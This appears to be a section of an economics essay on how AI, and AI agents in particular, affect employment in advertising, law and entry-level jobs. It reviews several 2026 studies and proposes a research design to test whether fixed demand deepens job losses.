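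Official statistics spread advertising staff across several occupations. The Bureau expects 4.2% more art directors and 1.8% more public relations specialists by 2035, though many people in these jobs work outside advertising. The workforces of WPP and Omnicom each fell by 6.4% in a year, largely because of lost business and a merger, so they aren't evidence that the official forecasts are too high.

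**Lawyers.** *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) reports that American legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, some 20,800 more than a year earlier. This count includes support staff, so growth elsewhere in the industry has so far outweighed any fall in paralegal jobs.

FindLaw reports that the law school class of 2025 found 7.7% fewer jobs than the class before it, and that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5% fewer graduates. The class was also 7.0% smaller, which accounts for nearly all of both declines.

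### Young workers and job advertisements

Studies of the whole economy find the clearest signs of AI's effect among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. It found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations has fallen 19% behind employment in less exposed ones, which is the gap mentioned in the first section. It found nothing similar among experienced workers.

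The 19% figure is the gap in employment relative to the less-exposed group, not a fall of 19%. If employment in the less-exposed group grew by 10%, employment in the exposed group fell by about 11%. If employment in the less-exposed group fell by 5%, employment in the exposed group fell by 23%.

AI may not be the only cause of the gap that the team first reported in 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Gan reports that Lambert and Schindler found that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be suited to remote work. When they accounted for both factors, the effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared. Interest rates and remote work could both fit the lack of a gap among experienced workers, because a slowdown in hiring hurts newcomers first. In Denmark, effects on employment were smaller than 1%, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona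 and colleagues, but that evidence dates from 2025 or earlier.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares companies instead of occupations. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, to track the use of AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or searching a database. Agents' share of the text that OpenRouter handled rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

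For each listed company, the researchers measured how closely its share price followed weekly growth in agent use, after adjusting for movements in the overall market. They also examined 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 companies. Advertisements grew 2.11% less over six months, and 3.20% less over nine, at companies that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure.

The gap was larger after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Job advertisements at companies that had scored one standard deviation higher before the release grew 4.73% less over the next six months. Borri and colleagues found no such relationship before the release. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no clear effect on senior ones.

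A high score means that a company's shares tend to rise when agent use grows, which suggests that investors expect the company to benefit. If they are right, companies with high scores are hiring less without losing revenue, and labour's share of that revenue is falling. Advertised wages did not fall.

Share prices respond to many things at once, so the study's score may capture something other than agents. A company may also advertise fewer jobs because fewer people leave, and comparing companies can't show whether others hired more. But the study does provide direct evidence about exposure measures, because standard occupational scores predicted little about changes in job advertisements once Borri and colleagues allowed for each company's characteristics.

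### Testing whether fixed demand makes losses larger

None of these results shows whether AI removes more jobs where attention or rank is fixed than in equally exposed occupations where demand can grow. The studies sort jobs by exposure, age, seniority or employer, not by how spending responds to lower prices.

The Daily Herald reports that American employment of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4% by 2035 and arts and media jobs to grow slightly. These figures are weak evidence that jobs are safer where attention is fixed, because the groups may not be equally exposed to automation, and demand for customer service is also fairly fixed, since most people call only when they have a problem.

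The theory predicts different results for three kinds of market. Suppose AI cuts labour's share from 60% to 40% in each and wages don't change. Employment then falls by 53% if the pool shrinks by 30% because demand is satiated, by 33% if the pool is fixed, as in many contests and attention markets, and by 13% if the pool grows by 30%. A study that put tax preparers and litigators in the same "fixed" group would miss the difference between the first two cases.

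To test this, researchers could classify occupations using data from before 2022, such as how spending responded to earlier price cuts. They should do this before looking at recent employment, so the results can't influence the classification. Within each kind of market, they would then compare more and less exposed occupations that had been growing at similar rates. If employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind by 10 percentage points in markets with a fixed pool and by 4 points in markets where demand could grow, the fixed pool would be associated with an extra loss of 6 points.

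Comparing people in the same occupation would be even more convincing. A study could compare lawyers who handle lawsuits with lawyers who write wills, for example, or editors of advertising-funded videos with editors of training films. This matters because the link Gan found between execution work and slow employment growth shrank by about four-fifths when Gan compared occupations only with others in the same broad family.

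Such a study would need data on revenue and total pay as well as employment, to show which term in the identity had changed. It would also need tax records or similar data for the self-employed. Without them, it would leave out most writers and could miss people who stay in an occupation but earn much less.
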